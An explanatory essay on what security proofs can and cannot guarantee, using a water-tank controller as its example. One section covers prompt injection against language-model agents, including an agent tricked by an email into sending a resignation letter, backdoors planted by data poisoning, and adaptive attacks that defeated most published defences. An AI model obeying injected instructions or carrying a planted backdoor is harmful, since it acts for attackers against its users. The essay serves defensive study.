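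Delaying updates works much better against crashes and malware that is quickly noticed than against a patient attacker. SolarWinds' customers had the backdoor for months, so a one-day delay would have made no difference. The delay also holds back urgent repairs, and attackers can use that time to study a repair and find the flaw it fixes. An exception for urgent repairs would help, but an attacker would get around the delay by labeling a malicious update urgent.

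### Installing only what comes with a proof

All these defences are about where an update came from and whether anyone has noticed a problem with it. In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee developed an alternative called proof-carrying code, in which the recipient checks what the program does and needn't trust the sender at all. For the tank, it could work like this:

1. The town fixes a specification. For example, the valve must be shut whenever the reading is above 90, and the program must never use memory outside its own area.
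2. The supplier sends a program in the form that the controller will run, together with a proof.
3. The controller works out from the program a logical statement that implies the specification.
4. A small checker verifies every step of the proof of that statement. The controller installs the program only if the proof is complete.

Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical. If somebody tampers with the program in transit, the proof will normally fail the check. If it still passes, the altered program also meets the specification.

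Because the proof is about the finished program, the programmers, dependencies, compiler, build server and signing keys are no longer part of the trusted computing base for anything the specification covers. A login program with Thompson's secret password would fail a specification that allows only registered passwords. CrowdStrike's rules would have failed a check of memory use if the proof covered the rules together with the program that read them.

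But the specification rules out only the behavior that somebody thought to rule out. A malicious update that never opens the valve satisfies both conditions and leaves the town without water. The town can add a condition that the valve must open whenever the reading is below 20, but the attacker could then write an update that opens and closes the valve every second until it wears out.

The town could go further and prescribe the valve's position for every possible sequence of inputs, so that a malicious update couldn't move the valve wrongly. Legitimate updates could then do little beyond making the program faster or smaller, because they couldn't change how the valve behaves either. An attacker who can supply an update can use any freedom that the specification leaves for useful changes, which is a good reason to keep signatures as well as proofs. Version checks are also still necessary,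 since an older program with a valid proof may have a flaw that the specification doesn't cover.

The checker can also be wrong. It is much smaller than a compiler or an operating system, which makes it easier to get right, but even the kernel of Lean, a widely used proof checker, has had a flaw. An attacker who finds such a flaw can get any program accepted by attaching a false proof to it.

The town may eventually need to change the specification, for example to raise the limit from 90 to 95 after installing a higher overflow pipe. The controller can itself check whether a new specification is at least as strict as the old one, since this is another statement to prove. Accepting every stricter specification automatically isn't quite safe, though, because "the valve is always shut" is also stricter. Raising the limit makes the specification looser, and no proof from the old rules can justify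 that. Somebody with authority has to approve the change, and the controller has to verify that approval, which again means relying on keys and signers.

Replacing the checker raises a similar problem. The old checker can verify a proof that the new one accepts only what the old one would have accepted, which is enough for a faster version. But if the old checker is being replaced because it has a flaw, an attacker may be able to use that flaw to get their own replacement approved. If the new checker uses stronger logical principles, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem generally prevents the old one from proving that those principles are consistent. The manufacturer could avoid these problems by storing the checker in permanent memory, but then could not fix any flaw in it.

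Still, these changes should be rare, so the town can make them inconvenient. It could require all five employees to sign and a technician to turn a key at the tank. An attacker on the internet couldn't then change the specification or the checker without help from someone on site, though he could still try to convince the town's engineers that 95 is a safe limit when it isn't.

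## Learned components that read untrusted text and images

Suppose the tank's operator installs an assistant built on a language model to answer email. It reads messages from residents and contractors, pays bills and can send `SET` commands to the controller. A contractor writes, "Please keep the tank below 40 percent on Thursday while we repair the overflow pipe."

Whether the assistant should lower the target depends on who really wrote the message, whether the town ordered a repair, and how much authority contractors have over the tank. No parser can determine this, because the message would be ordinary English even if a vandal had sent it.

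### Why there is no specification

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that a computer has adjusted to fit examples. It repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text it has received. It receives the developer's standing instructions, the operator's request and the contractor's email in one stream.

Databases once had a similar problem. In an SQL injection attack, an attacker types part of a database command into a web form, and the website pastes it into its own command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains that language models have no such separation. Developers can mark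 the email as data and train the model to ignore instructions in it, but this only makes the model less likely to follow them.

A strict separation would also be the wrong specification for many tasks. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that an agent has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool. An agent summarising a bug report may also find that the report depends on another one, and sensibly decide to read both. Nobody has written a general rule that permits such behaviour and forbids every attack.

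Engineers could still prove that the software multiplies the network's numbers correctly. That would help rule out weird machines, but it wouldn't stop an assistant from obeying a vandal's email, because the multiplication is correct in that case too. Christodorescu and colleagues call the model a probabilistic part of the trusted computing base. Even if it enforces a rule 99 percent of the time, an attacker can search for inputs that make it fail.

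### Attacks through images, text and training data

Researchers first studied this problem in image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a network misread it, often through pixel changes too slight for people to notice. A doctored road sign is a physical version.

Images allow a partial specification, that an invisible change should not change the answer. Some methods can certify this for individual images. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the best one in 2022 had a certified accuracy of 77.8 percent on a standard test against very small changes. Against changes three times as large, which were still invisible, this fell to 54.6 percent. The best ordinary classifier scored 91 percent when nobody was attacking it. The specification also doesn't cover attacks such as rotating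 the picture or putting a sticker on the sign. Even a partial specification like this is hard to find for email, because adding the word "not" *should* change what the assistant does.

Prompt injection means placing instructions in content that a model will read, so that the model acts for the attacker instead of the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which a malicious email in the user's inbox contained instructions for the company's browser agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the letter.

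In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in the text that a company uses to train its model, much of which comes from the public web. Poisoning can create a backdoor, meaning bad behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents for a large model as for a small one. Researchers had assumed that the attacker needed a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters each, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size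 learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text.

Producing gibberish is a fairly harmless goal, and a model with 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. But when they poisoned that later stage directly, to make a model comply with harmful requests, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the amount of clean data. Poisoning therefore doesn't seem to get harder as training sets grow, while the defender has more text to check.

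### What happened when attackers adapted

Developers have published many defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around the model's rules. Most did very well in their original tests, which used a fixed list of known attacks or generic automated attacks.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 of these defences against attackers who changed their methods to suit each one. The researchers, several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, mostly used programs that propose an attack, score the result and try again. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked by hand. For most defences, the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. These are some of the results for prompt injection:

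| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PIGuard | Uses a second network to flag suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

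Fixed attacks had succeeded against the first two defences only about 1 or 2 percent of the time. The tests differed between defences, so the table does not rank them. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent, and the human attackers collectively succeeded in all.

All 12 defences rely on a neural network to recognise or resist the attack. Adding a second network as a filter gives the attacker two networks to fool, and Nasr and colleagues found that even combined filters failed. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

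### Newer models are harder to hijack

Frontier models have improved a lot since then. In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, which was more robust than its rivals. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time, ten attempts 33.6 percent and a hundred attempts 63 percent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. (If the attempts had been independent, a hundred would have succeeded about 99 percent of the time, so some targets must have been much harder than others.)

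Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) gives results for Claude Fable 5.1 on a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The attack success rate was 0.1 percent after one attempt and 1.0 percent after 15. Among other companies' models, the lowest rate after 15 attempts was 9.2 percent, and most were between 24 and 53 percent.

These numbers probably make the models look more secure than they are. Gray Swan collected the attacks in competitions against other models, and Anthropic excludes any model targeted in them because attackers tailor their attacks to their targets. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it also means that nobody adapted these attacks to Fable 5.1. New attacks can change the results considerably. The Decoder had earlier reported a rate of 2.0 percent after 15 attempts for Opus 5, another Anthropic model. After the benchmark gained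 nine scenarios and 670 attacks, Opus 5's rate was 4.8 percent.

OpenAI tests its models with an automated attacker, GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions. In OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks, which are hidden in material the model reads, Sol failed 3.77 percent of the time and Luna, a smaller model in the same family, failed 2.94 percent of the time.

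Robustness has risen along with capability, but capability alone doesn't explain the rise. Other companies' frontier models are far less robust than Anthropic's, and Luna is more robust than Sol, even though Sol is more capable. Training against attacks probably accounts for much of the difference. Safeguards around the model also help. VentureBeat reports that attacks on a browser agent using Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5 percent of the time without these safeguards and 0.5 percent with them.

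Automated attackers have improved too. In the 2025 study, human attackers did better than the automated search. In a more recent test against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios and human attackers in 13 percent, according to OpenAI.

A low average attack success rate can also be misleading when thousands of people use the same model. An attacker can try emails on his own copy of the assistant until one works, then send that email to everyone else, and it will probably work on many of their copies too.

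OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", though the company expects to keep reducing the risk. The NCSC's David C wrote the same month that it may never be possible to prevent prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. He recommends using ordinary code to limit what the model can do, and passes on the rule that when a model reads information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's.

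Under this rule, as under Biba's low-water mark policy, the assistant would lose permission to move the valve as soon as it read a resident's email.

### Keeping the planner away from the email

One way around this is to split the assistant in two. The programmer Simon Willison proposed a version called the dual-LLM pattern in 2023, with one model that plans and another that reads. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, has the planning model write a program and adds rules about where data may go. Suppose the operator says, "Pay the pump contractor's latest invoice." A system like CaMeL would handle it roughly like this:

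1. The planner, a language model, sees the operator's request but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, gets the amount and pays that amount to the contractor's account.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A second language model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the amount. The program stores the amount as a variable, and the planner never sees it.
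4. The software labels the amount as coming from the email, and attaches the same label to anything it calculates from it.
5. Before each action, the software checks the labels against the town's rules. For example, an amount from an email may go into a payment only if the contractor is on an approved list and the payment is under 5,000 dollars.

If the email contains an instruction to send all the town's money to a stranger, the reading model may well follow it, but that model cannot make payments. The program was complete before anybody opened the email, so the email can't add a step to it.

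A proof about the surrounding software can allow for every possible output of the reading model, so nobody has to specify what the model should understand. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) includes a machine-checked proof of this kind about an agent that handles private notes. Without labels, an injection can make the reading model copy the notes into a reply, which the program then sends. With CaMeL-style labels, the software blocks the reply whatever the reading model does.

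An attacker who can see the full contents of refused requests may learn about the notes, but seeing only which tool the software refused is harmless. Secrets can also leak through the program's choices. If the program sends a message only when an email mentions a burst pipe, anyone who sees that message learns something about the email, even if the message contains none of its text. Labels that follow data but not choices miss this kind of leak, which CaMeL has a stricter mode intended to cover. *The LLMbda Calculus* argues that neither CaMeL nor FIDES, a similar design, gives a sound guarantee for agents that can write arbitrary programs.

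The planner is still a language model and remains in the trusted computing base. If the operator pastes a malicious email into the request, the planner will read it. Otherwise an outsider has no direct way to influence the planner, so this design is much safer than one in which the planner reads the mail itself.

### What the separation costs

"Defeating Prompt Injections by Design," the paper that introduced CaMeL, reports that the system completed 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel work for AI agents, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system.

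Other designs have lost more of their usefulness to security checks. *SPA*, which also plans first, completed 53 percent of AgentDojo tasks without label checks and 29 percent with them. The checks stopped about half of all attempts, typically because the plan needed to put untrusted data into a sensitive action. Attacks succeeded in 4 of 949 runs without the checks and in none with them.

These results may understate the value of the label checks, because AgentDojo's standard attacks are fixed. An attacker who adapted might succeed more often against a system that had only the planning step, but the label checks would still block forbidden flows, provided the rules and the software are correct.

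Some requests don't fit this design. If the operator says, "Do whatever the contractor's email asks," the planner can't write the program without knowing the email's contents. The software could ask the operator to approve each action, but Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) that tired people approve unsafe actions.

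### Steering the agent within its rules

The reading model can still return the wrong amount. If the invoice is for $400 and a hidden sentence makes the model report $4,900, the payment satisfies every rule in the example. A list of approved payees also doesn't prevent repeated payments. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes an injection that pays a listed biller a second time. A planner that fixes the number of payments in advance would prevent that, but the amount could still be wrong.

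Summaries are even harder to protect. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send the day's schedule to his boss. A malicious calendar entry can't change the recipient but can change anything in the message. Similarly, if the town asks for a summary of three bids for a new pump, one bidder's document could make the reading model praise that bid and invent a ten-year guarantee. The operator then chooses the wrong bidder, though the agent has done nothing forbidden.

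Restricting what the reading model can return helps, as does having it read each document separately. If the model can only answer whether a file is an invoice, an attacker can at most get a malicious file classified as one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that the attacker could do the same by submitting an actual invoice. For the pump bids, a separate reader for each document would keep one bidder from changing the description of another's bid.

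With these restrictions, a false answer from the reading model is much like a false reading from the tank's level sensor, and the rest of the system has to limit the damage. A second reading model could check the first, provided it is not a copy.

### Would a more capable model escape the problem?

Better judgment about sources should help a great deal. A competent human operator who gets an email telling him to lower the tank first looks up the repair order or calls the contractor on a number he already has. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) observes that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble the tricks people use on each other, and predicts that a maximally intelligent model would resist them better than a human.

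A public challenge provides some evidence for this beyond the benchmarks. In it, 6,000 attempts by email failed to extract a secret from an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6. Willison (2026) was impressed, but still advises against using such a system where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

The case against relying on capability is that a system can be excellent on average and still fail badly on inputs that somebody has searched for. FAR.AI's researchers showed this with KataGo, a superhuman Go program. They trained an opponent to exploit it, using less than 14 percent of the computing power that went into KataGo, and the opponent won 97 percent of its games. Go programs should be unusually hard to exploit because they learn by playing against an adversary.

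KataGo can't ask for advice or notice that a game looks suspicious, so it may be a poor guide to more general systems. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* acknowledges that current weaknesses may just reflect incompetence that will disappear. In 2023 it put the chance that nobody ever solves adversarial robustness at 35 percent, where "solved" meant only that attackers can't cause a catastrophe. Progress since then justifies somewhat more optimism, though stronger models also make attackers more capable.

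Even an assistant with perfect judgment can't always tell a forged request from a genuine one. If a thief has taken over the contractor's mailbox and phone and knows about a real repair order, his request to lower the tank gives the assistant the same evidence as a genuine one would. As with the corrupted level sensors, the assistant can only look for a level that is safe whether or not the request is genuine.

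## What a security proof assumes about hardware, surroundings and attackers

Suppose the town drops the assistant and goes back to a controller that accepts only signed `SET` commands. The manufacturer proves that the valve is shut whenever the sensor reads above 90, whatever messages arrive. The town's engineers want to conclude that nobody on the internet can open the valve at a reading of 95.

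They need two more premises. The proof is about a mathematical model of the controller, so the device has to behave like the model. The model also gives the attacker certain powers, such as sending any bytes to the network port, so real attackers must have no others. If $M$ is the model, $A$ the attacker's powers and $P$ the property, the argument is

$$\underbrace{M \text{ satisfies } P \text{ against } A}_{\text{proved}} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{the device matches } M \text{ and attackers have only } A}_{\text{assumed}} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the device satisfies } P$$

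If the proof is valid and somebody still opens the valve at 95, at least one of the proof's assumptions is false. So a system can have a valid security proof and still get hacked.

The device has to match the model only in ways that affect $P$. *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) discusses a model of an ARM processor that researchers used to prove that programs can't read each other's data. ARM's manual leaves some results "UNKNOWN", and the model represents all of them by one fixed value. This probably doesn't undermine the isolation proof. But somebody could use the same model to prove that an instruction always produces the same unknown result, which is false of real chips.

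### An old quarrel about proofs and programs

Murray and van Oorschot, building on work by Cormac Herley and van Oorschot, describe this as the difference between deductive and inductive claims. A theorem is deductive because it follows from axioms, whereas the claim that a real system is secure is inductive because it rests on observation of the world. People often treat a theorem as if it showed that a real system is secure. In February 2018, Google listed over 8,300 pages that mentioned the verified operating system kernel seL4 alongside terms like "unhackable" and "bug free", although the project's website explained why its proofs did not guarantee either.

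The dispute is much older than seL4. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that program verification was "bound to fail". They said a mathematical proof persuades people because other mathematicians read it, simplify it and use it in their own work. Even with that scrutiny, a published proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before a fatal flaw was found. They argued that nobody would give the same scrutiny to thousands of lines of symbols about a program, so errors would survive.

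Leslie Lamport replied in a *Letter to the Editor* that year that the paper made some excellent observations but drew wrong conclusions about verification. He complained that it compared sensible engineers who ignored verification with only its most naive supporters. Thirty years later, in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) accepted that proving is a social activity but saw no conflict with formal verification.

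De Millo and his co-authors were wrong about the proofs, because a small program can check every step. They were closer to the truth about the theorems, because people still have to decide whether a proved theorem is the one they wanted. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, told Murray and van Oorschot that he needed about a week's work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to lecture on it.

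In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer came closer to the modern argument. He held that people can reason with certainty about an algorithm, because it is a logical object, but can learn only from experience what a running program will do, because it is a physical process. Ten computer scientists signed an angry letter complaining that he misunderstood the field. His distinction is sound, but it applies equally to bridges. Engineers calculate the load that a model of a bridge can carry, and the calculation is useful even though the steel might be faulty.

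### What the seL4 proofs establish

An operating system's kernel has full control of the hardware. seL4 is a very small kernel whose main job is to keep other programs apart. Klein (2009) announced a proof that seL4's code always does what its specification prescribes, the first such proof of functional correctness for a complete general-purpose kernel.

At that time seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed seL4, the proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and was itself 200,000 lines long. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts the work on this proof at 11 person-years, not counting reusable tools. The kernel now has 10,000 to 12,000 lines, and the proofs have grown to well over a million lines.

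Researchers have since added several results:

- Integrity: a program can't change data without permission.
- Availability: a program can't take resources from another without permission.
- Confidentiality: a program can't learn another's secrets through the channels in the model.
- Binary correctness: the compiled file does what the C code prescribes, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

Heiser notes that these results apply only to seL4 on a single processor core. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists a multi-core version as work in progress. *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* announces the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, which Heiser had expected by the middle of 2026.

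### What they take for granted

The seL4 project publishes its assumptions, which is unusually helpful. This table draws mainly on seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

| Assumption | What could go wrong | How people deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly code (on Arm) are correct | The kernel mishandles a switch between programs | Manual review |
| The code that starts the kernel is correct (about 1,200 lines) | The kernel starts in a state the proof doesn't cover | Manual review, plus a proof for an earlier version |
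| The kernel manages caches and address translation properly | The processor uses outdated data | Manual review and tests |
| Devices don't overwrite the kernel's memory | A network card replaces part of the kernel | Verified drivers, or hardware that restricts the device |
| The processor works as the model predicts | Almost anything | Testing, and running it within its limits |
| The model includes every way that information can leak (confidentiality only) | A secret leaks through timing | The developers know this assumption is false |
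| The logic is consistent and the proof checker is right | The proof is worthless | A small checker, with a second one available |

The list of assumptions is short partly because one assumption can include many unstated ones. For example, "the processor works as the model predicts" covers every detail of the processor, including those the model leaves out.

In 2012, seL4's researchers finished their proof about information flow and warned in the paper that it might miss a part of the processor that the kernel never read. Within a month, Anna Lyons found such a part. ARM processors keep a small record that helps programs coordinate their access to memory. The kernel did not clear this record when switching between programs, so one program could use it to signal to another that was supposed to be isolated from it. The theorem was still true because the proof's model did not include the record.

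Some assumptions also restrict how the owner can use the system. NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre where the team then worked, listed two conditions for the information-flow proof: devices could not access memory directly, and the kernel could not deliver their interrupts, the signals a device sends when it needs attention. A driver therefore had to keep checking its device for events. If the town turns interrupts back on to make the controller respond faster, the information-flow proof no longer applies to how it uses the kernel.

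Researchers can also change a design to make a proof easier. Two cryptographers added a message to WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections, so that they could prove it secure with standard techniques. Murray and van Oorschot point out that the proof covers a protocol nobody had deployed, and that it is hard to tell whether the added message stops a real attack. They also warn that researchers can make a proof easier by assuming a weaker attacker.

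### Memory that changes when nobody writes to it

Almost every proof about software assumes that a memory cell keeps its value until the program writes to it. Modern memory stores each bit as a tiny electric charge in closely packed rows of cells. Reading one row repeatedly can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. An attacker can cause this effect, called Rowhammer, by reading only memory that he is allowed to read.

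In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues found such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, including all those made in 2012 and 2013. Most of the older modules had none. The usual assumption about memory was reasonable for a long time but became false as manufacturers made the cells smaller.

The next year, Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien used Rowhammer to take over a Linux computer by flipping bits in the tables that determine which memory each program may use. The same thing could happen under seL4. Even if the kernel wrote a correct table and all the verified code ran as specified, an attacker could change the table without writing to it. Heiser accepts that "all bets are off" in that case.

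### Spectre

The Spectre attacks, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploit branch prediction. A fast processor predicts which way a program will branch, continues running the program without waiting to find out, and undoes the work if the prediction was wrong.

Suppose the town rents a server that stores the tank's last 100 readings, and anyone may ask for reading number `i`. The program checks that `i` is less than 100 before looking it up. An attacker who runs another program on the same processor could work like this:

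1. He makes many valid requests, so the processor learns to expect that the check will succeed.
2. He sends a much larger `i`, which points past the readings to one byte of a secret key. The processor guesses that the check will succeed and reads the byte.
3. The program's next instruction uses the result to choose an entry from another table. The processor copies that entry into its cache, a small and fast memory.
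4. The processor finishes the check, finds that it guessed wrong and discards the results. But the entry stays in the cache.
5. The attacker measures how long each of the table's 256 possible entries takes to load. The fast one reveals the byte.

Somebody could have proved beforehand that the program never uses a reading outside the list, and the proof would still be correct, since the processor discards the result. But the usual model of a processor has no guessing and no cache, so the attack can't occur in it.

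*Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) presents Spectre as a violation of seL4's confidentiality guarantee. This isn't quite fair, because the 2013 announcement said that the proof "doesn't cover timing channels". But Spectre did show that this exclusion mattered far more than most people had thought.

Murray and van Oorschot ask whether a proof loses all its value when one of its many assumptions fails. Spectre and Rowhammer suggest that the answer depends on which assumption fails. Only seL4's confidentiality proof assumes that there are no hidden leaks, so Spectre does not affect the integrity proof. Rowhammer undermines both proofs, because everything in the model relies on memory.

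### Wi-Fi keys installed twice

Systems with security proofs can be attacked even when their hardware is not at fault. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack on WPA2, the protocol that protected most Wi-Fi networks. Researchers had proved years earlier that its four-message handshake keeps the new session key secret and lets each side confirm who the other is, and the attack contradicted neither result.

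Suppose the tank controller joins the town's Wi-Fi network. When it receives the third message, it installs the session key, sets its packet counter to zero and sends the fourth. If the fourth message gets lost, the access point sends the third one again. The controller then installs the same key a second time and resets the counter.

An attacker between the two devices can cause this by blocking the fourth message. The controller encrypts each packet by combining it with a string of bits $K$, which it computes from the key and the counter. After the reset, it uses the same strings again. If it encrypts packets $m_1$ and $m_2$ with the same $K$, the attacker can combine the results:

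$$(m_1 \oplus K) \oplus (m_2 \oplus K) = m_1 \oplus m_2$$

Here $\oplus$ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. An attacker who can guess $m_1$, perhaps because it is a routine status message, can now work out $m_2$. He never learns the key. (Some Linux and Android devices did worse. They had erased the key from memory after the first installation, so the second time they installed a key of all zeros.)

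The earlier proofs covered how the two sides agree on a key, but their model didn't include installing it. A simple repair stops a device from resetting the counter for a key it is already using. In 2020, Cas Cremers and colleagues modelled the protocol in more detail, including key installation and counters, and proved that the repaired version resists this type of attack.

### Problems that nobody can solve quickly

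The controller also relies on digital signatures, and proofs about them usually assume that some mathematical problem is hard. RSA, a widely used system, has a public number $N$ that is the product of two secret primes. For well-designed RSA signatures, cryptographers have proved that a successful forger could also solve a certain problem about $N$. Anyone who can find the primes can solve that problem, but nobody has proved that finding them is hard. Even a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't settle this, because factoring might be one of the easier problems in NP.

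The assumption concerns mathematics, but it is inductive like the others because it rests on decades of failed attempts. It also depends on the size of $N$. The public record for the RSA challenge numbers stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026) describes how the record then rose twice, first to 862 bits and then to 896. In both cases, AI coding agents adapted existing software to run on graphics processors. Stephen Weis of Anthropic, who set the second record, considers 1024-bit keys vulnerable to many organisations that own large numbers of these processors.

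That is plausible. By the standard formula for the best published method, factoring a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one. A 2048-bit number takes about a billion times as much as a 1024-bit one, so these records are no immediate threat to the longer keys in common use. (A large quantum computer would be.)

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA that its AI agents had found with human guidance. One gets around older protections for signatures, and the other concerns factoring many keys in bulk (Digg, November 2026, *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA*). The US government had already told its agencies to stop signing with such keys after 2013. A town whose controller has a 1024-bit update key in permanent memory would still have a problem, even though the proof about its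 signature scheme would remain valid.

### Is a proof only as good as its assumptions?

By definition, a proof can never be better than its assumptions. Critics of verification often point this out, but it is also true of every other way of gaining confidence in a system. Klein, Andronick and colleagues note in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that testing assumes the tests resemble the inputs and conditions the system will face in use, and this is a lot to assume for an operating system.

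A security proof is more useful if defenders can shorten its list of assumptions and check those that remain. Anyone looking for a flaw can already ignore the thousands of lines of code the proof covers. seL4's list used to include the compiler but no longer does, at least on processors where the binary proof applies. The project believes that all the specific assumptions about its own code could also be removed.

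Böhme argues that people should improve the model as well as repair the system after every successful attack. This has worked quite well so far. After Lyons found the forgotten record, colleagues used a detailed model of the ARM instruction set to look for other state that the kernel failed to clear. The Wi-Fi attack led to proofs that include the counter.

This method can't show that a model is complete, but it does make attacks harder. If a verified system's model includes every familiar kind of mistake, an attacker has to find a new kind, whereas in ordinary software he only needs another mistake of a familiar kind. Discoveries like Rowhammer and Spectre are rare, but one of them can affect nearly every computer at once.

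### One proof from the program to the processor

Assumptions tend to fail where two parts of a system interact. A program's proof may rely on one description of the processor while the processor's designers work from another, much as the two web servers disagreed about a message's length.

In 2021, Andres Erbsen and colleagues removed several of these boundaries from a small system that switches a lightbulb on and off in response to network messages. They verified the application, the drivers, the compiler and a processor, and combined the results into a single theorem. The theorem covers only the signals that pass between the processor and the attached devices, so the programming language and the instruction set appear in the proof but not in its conclusion. An error in the description of the instruction set would either have made no difference to the lightbulb or have stopped the proofs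 from fitting together.

A system like this still relies on the network card, the tools that turn the processor's design into a circuit, and the proof checker. It is also far simpler than a computer that runs many programs. But it shows that a security proof can cover part of the hardware instead of assuming that all of it works.

seL4 has not closed all of these gaps even in software. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, explains that programmers rely on the kernel's manual, and nobody has yet proved that the formal specification implies everything the manual promises. Requests that wait for another program are the hardest, because any number of unrelated events can happen before the answer arrives. Sison describes proofs for some important cases as almost complete.

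### Agreements about guessing and time

Spectre was possible because the published description of a processor doesn't mention how long anything takes. Marco Guarnieri and colleagues proposed in 2021 that it should come with a contract about what the processor may leak. Let $s$ and $s'$ be two starting states that differ only in a secret, and let $p$ be a program. A processor satisfies the contract if

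$$\mathrm{Contract}(p,s)=\mathrm{Contract}(p,s') \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Attacker}(p,s)=\mathrm{Attacker}(p,s')$$

A hardware contract lists what a processor may leak, for example every memory address a program uses, including those it uses after the processor makes a wrong guess. The processor's designers have to show that if two runs of a program leak the same information under the contract, an attacker who can observe, say, the contents of the cache can't tell them apart. The programmer has to prove that the leaks the contract allows are the same for any two secrets. Together, these proofs show that the attacker's observations reveal nothing about the secret.

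Researchers have proved that some simple processors with public designs satisfy such contracts. Intel and other manufacturers don't publish their designs, so outsiders can only run random programs and look for violations. These tests have found some, but they can't prove that a processor has none.

A kernel can also use a method called time protection to stop one program's secrets from reaching another through the processor. The kernel gives each program its own part of the large caches, and it clears the smaller caches and the processor's other short-term records whenever it switches programs. Clearing can take longer if the previous program was busy, and that delay would itself leak information, so the kernel waits until a fixed time before starting the next program.

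Sison reports that the x86 and Arm processors in the original experiments had no instruction for clearing many of these records, so some leaks were impossible to close. The seL4 researchers, working with ETH Zurich, now have an open processor design that can clear these records, wait for a fixed time and divide its largest cache flexibly.

The proof is taking longer than planned. It has to track every memory address the kernel touches, because touching an address changes the cache. In a September talk, *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison (2026) explains that many existing proofs assumed nothing would change at points where this record now changes. The first plan broke those proofs in more than 685 places, not counting those the team had already fixed. On ordinary hardware, data can be shared without leaks by copying it between separate areas, but this adds roughly 19 to 34 percent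 overhead per page of memory.

### The last assumptions

Each of these projects proves something that was previously assumed, but the new proof has assumptions of its own. A proof about a program assumes that the processor works correctly, a proof about the processor assumes the same of its circuits, and a proof about the circuits assumes that transistors switch as they should. The seL4 project accepts that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and that people have to check them by other means.

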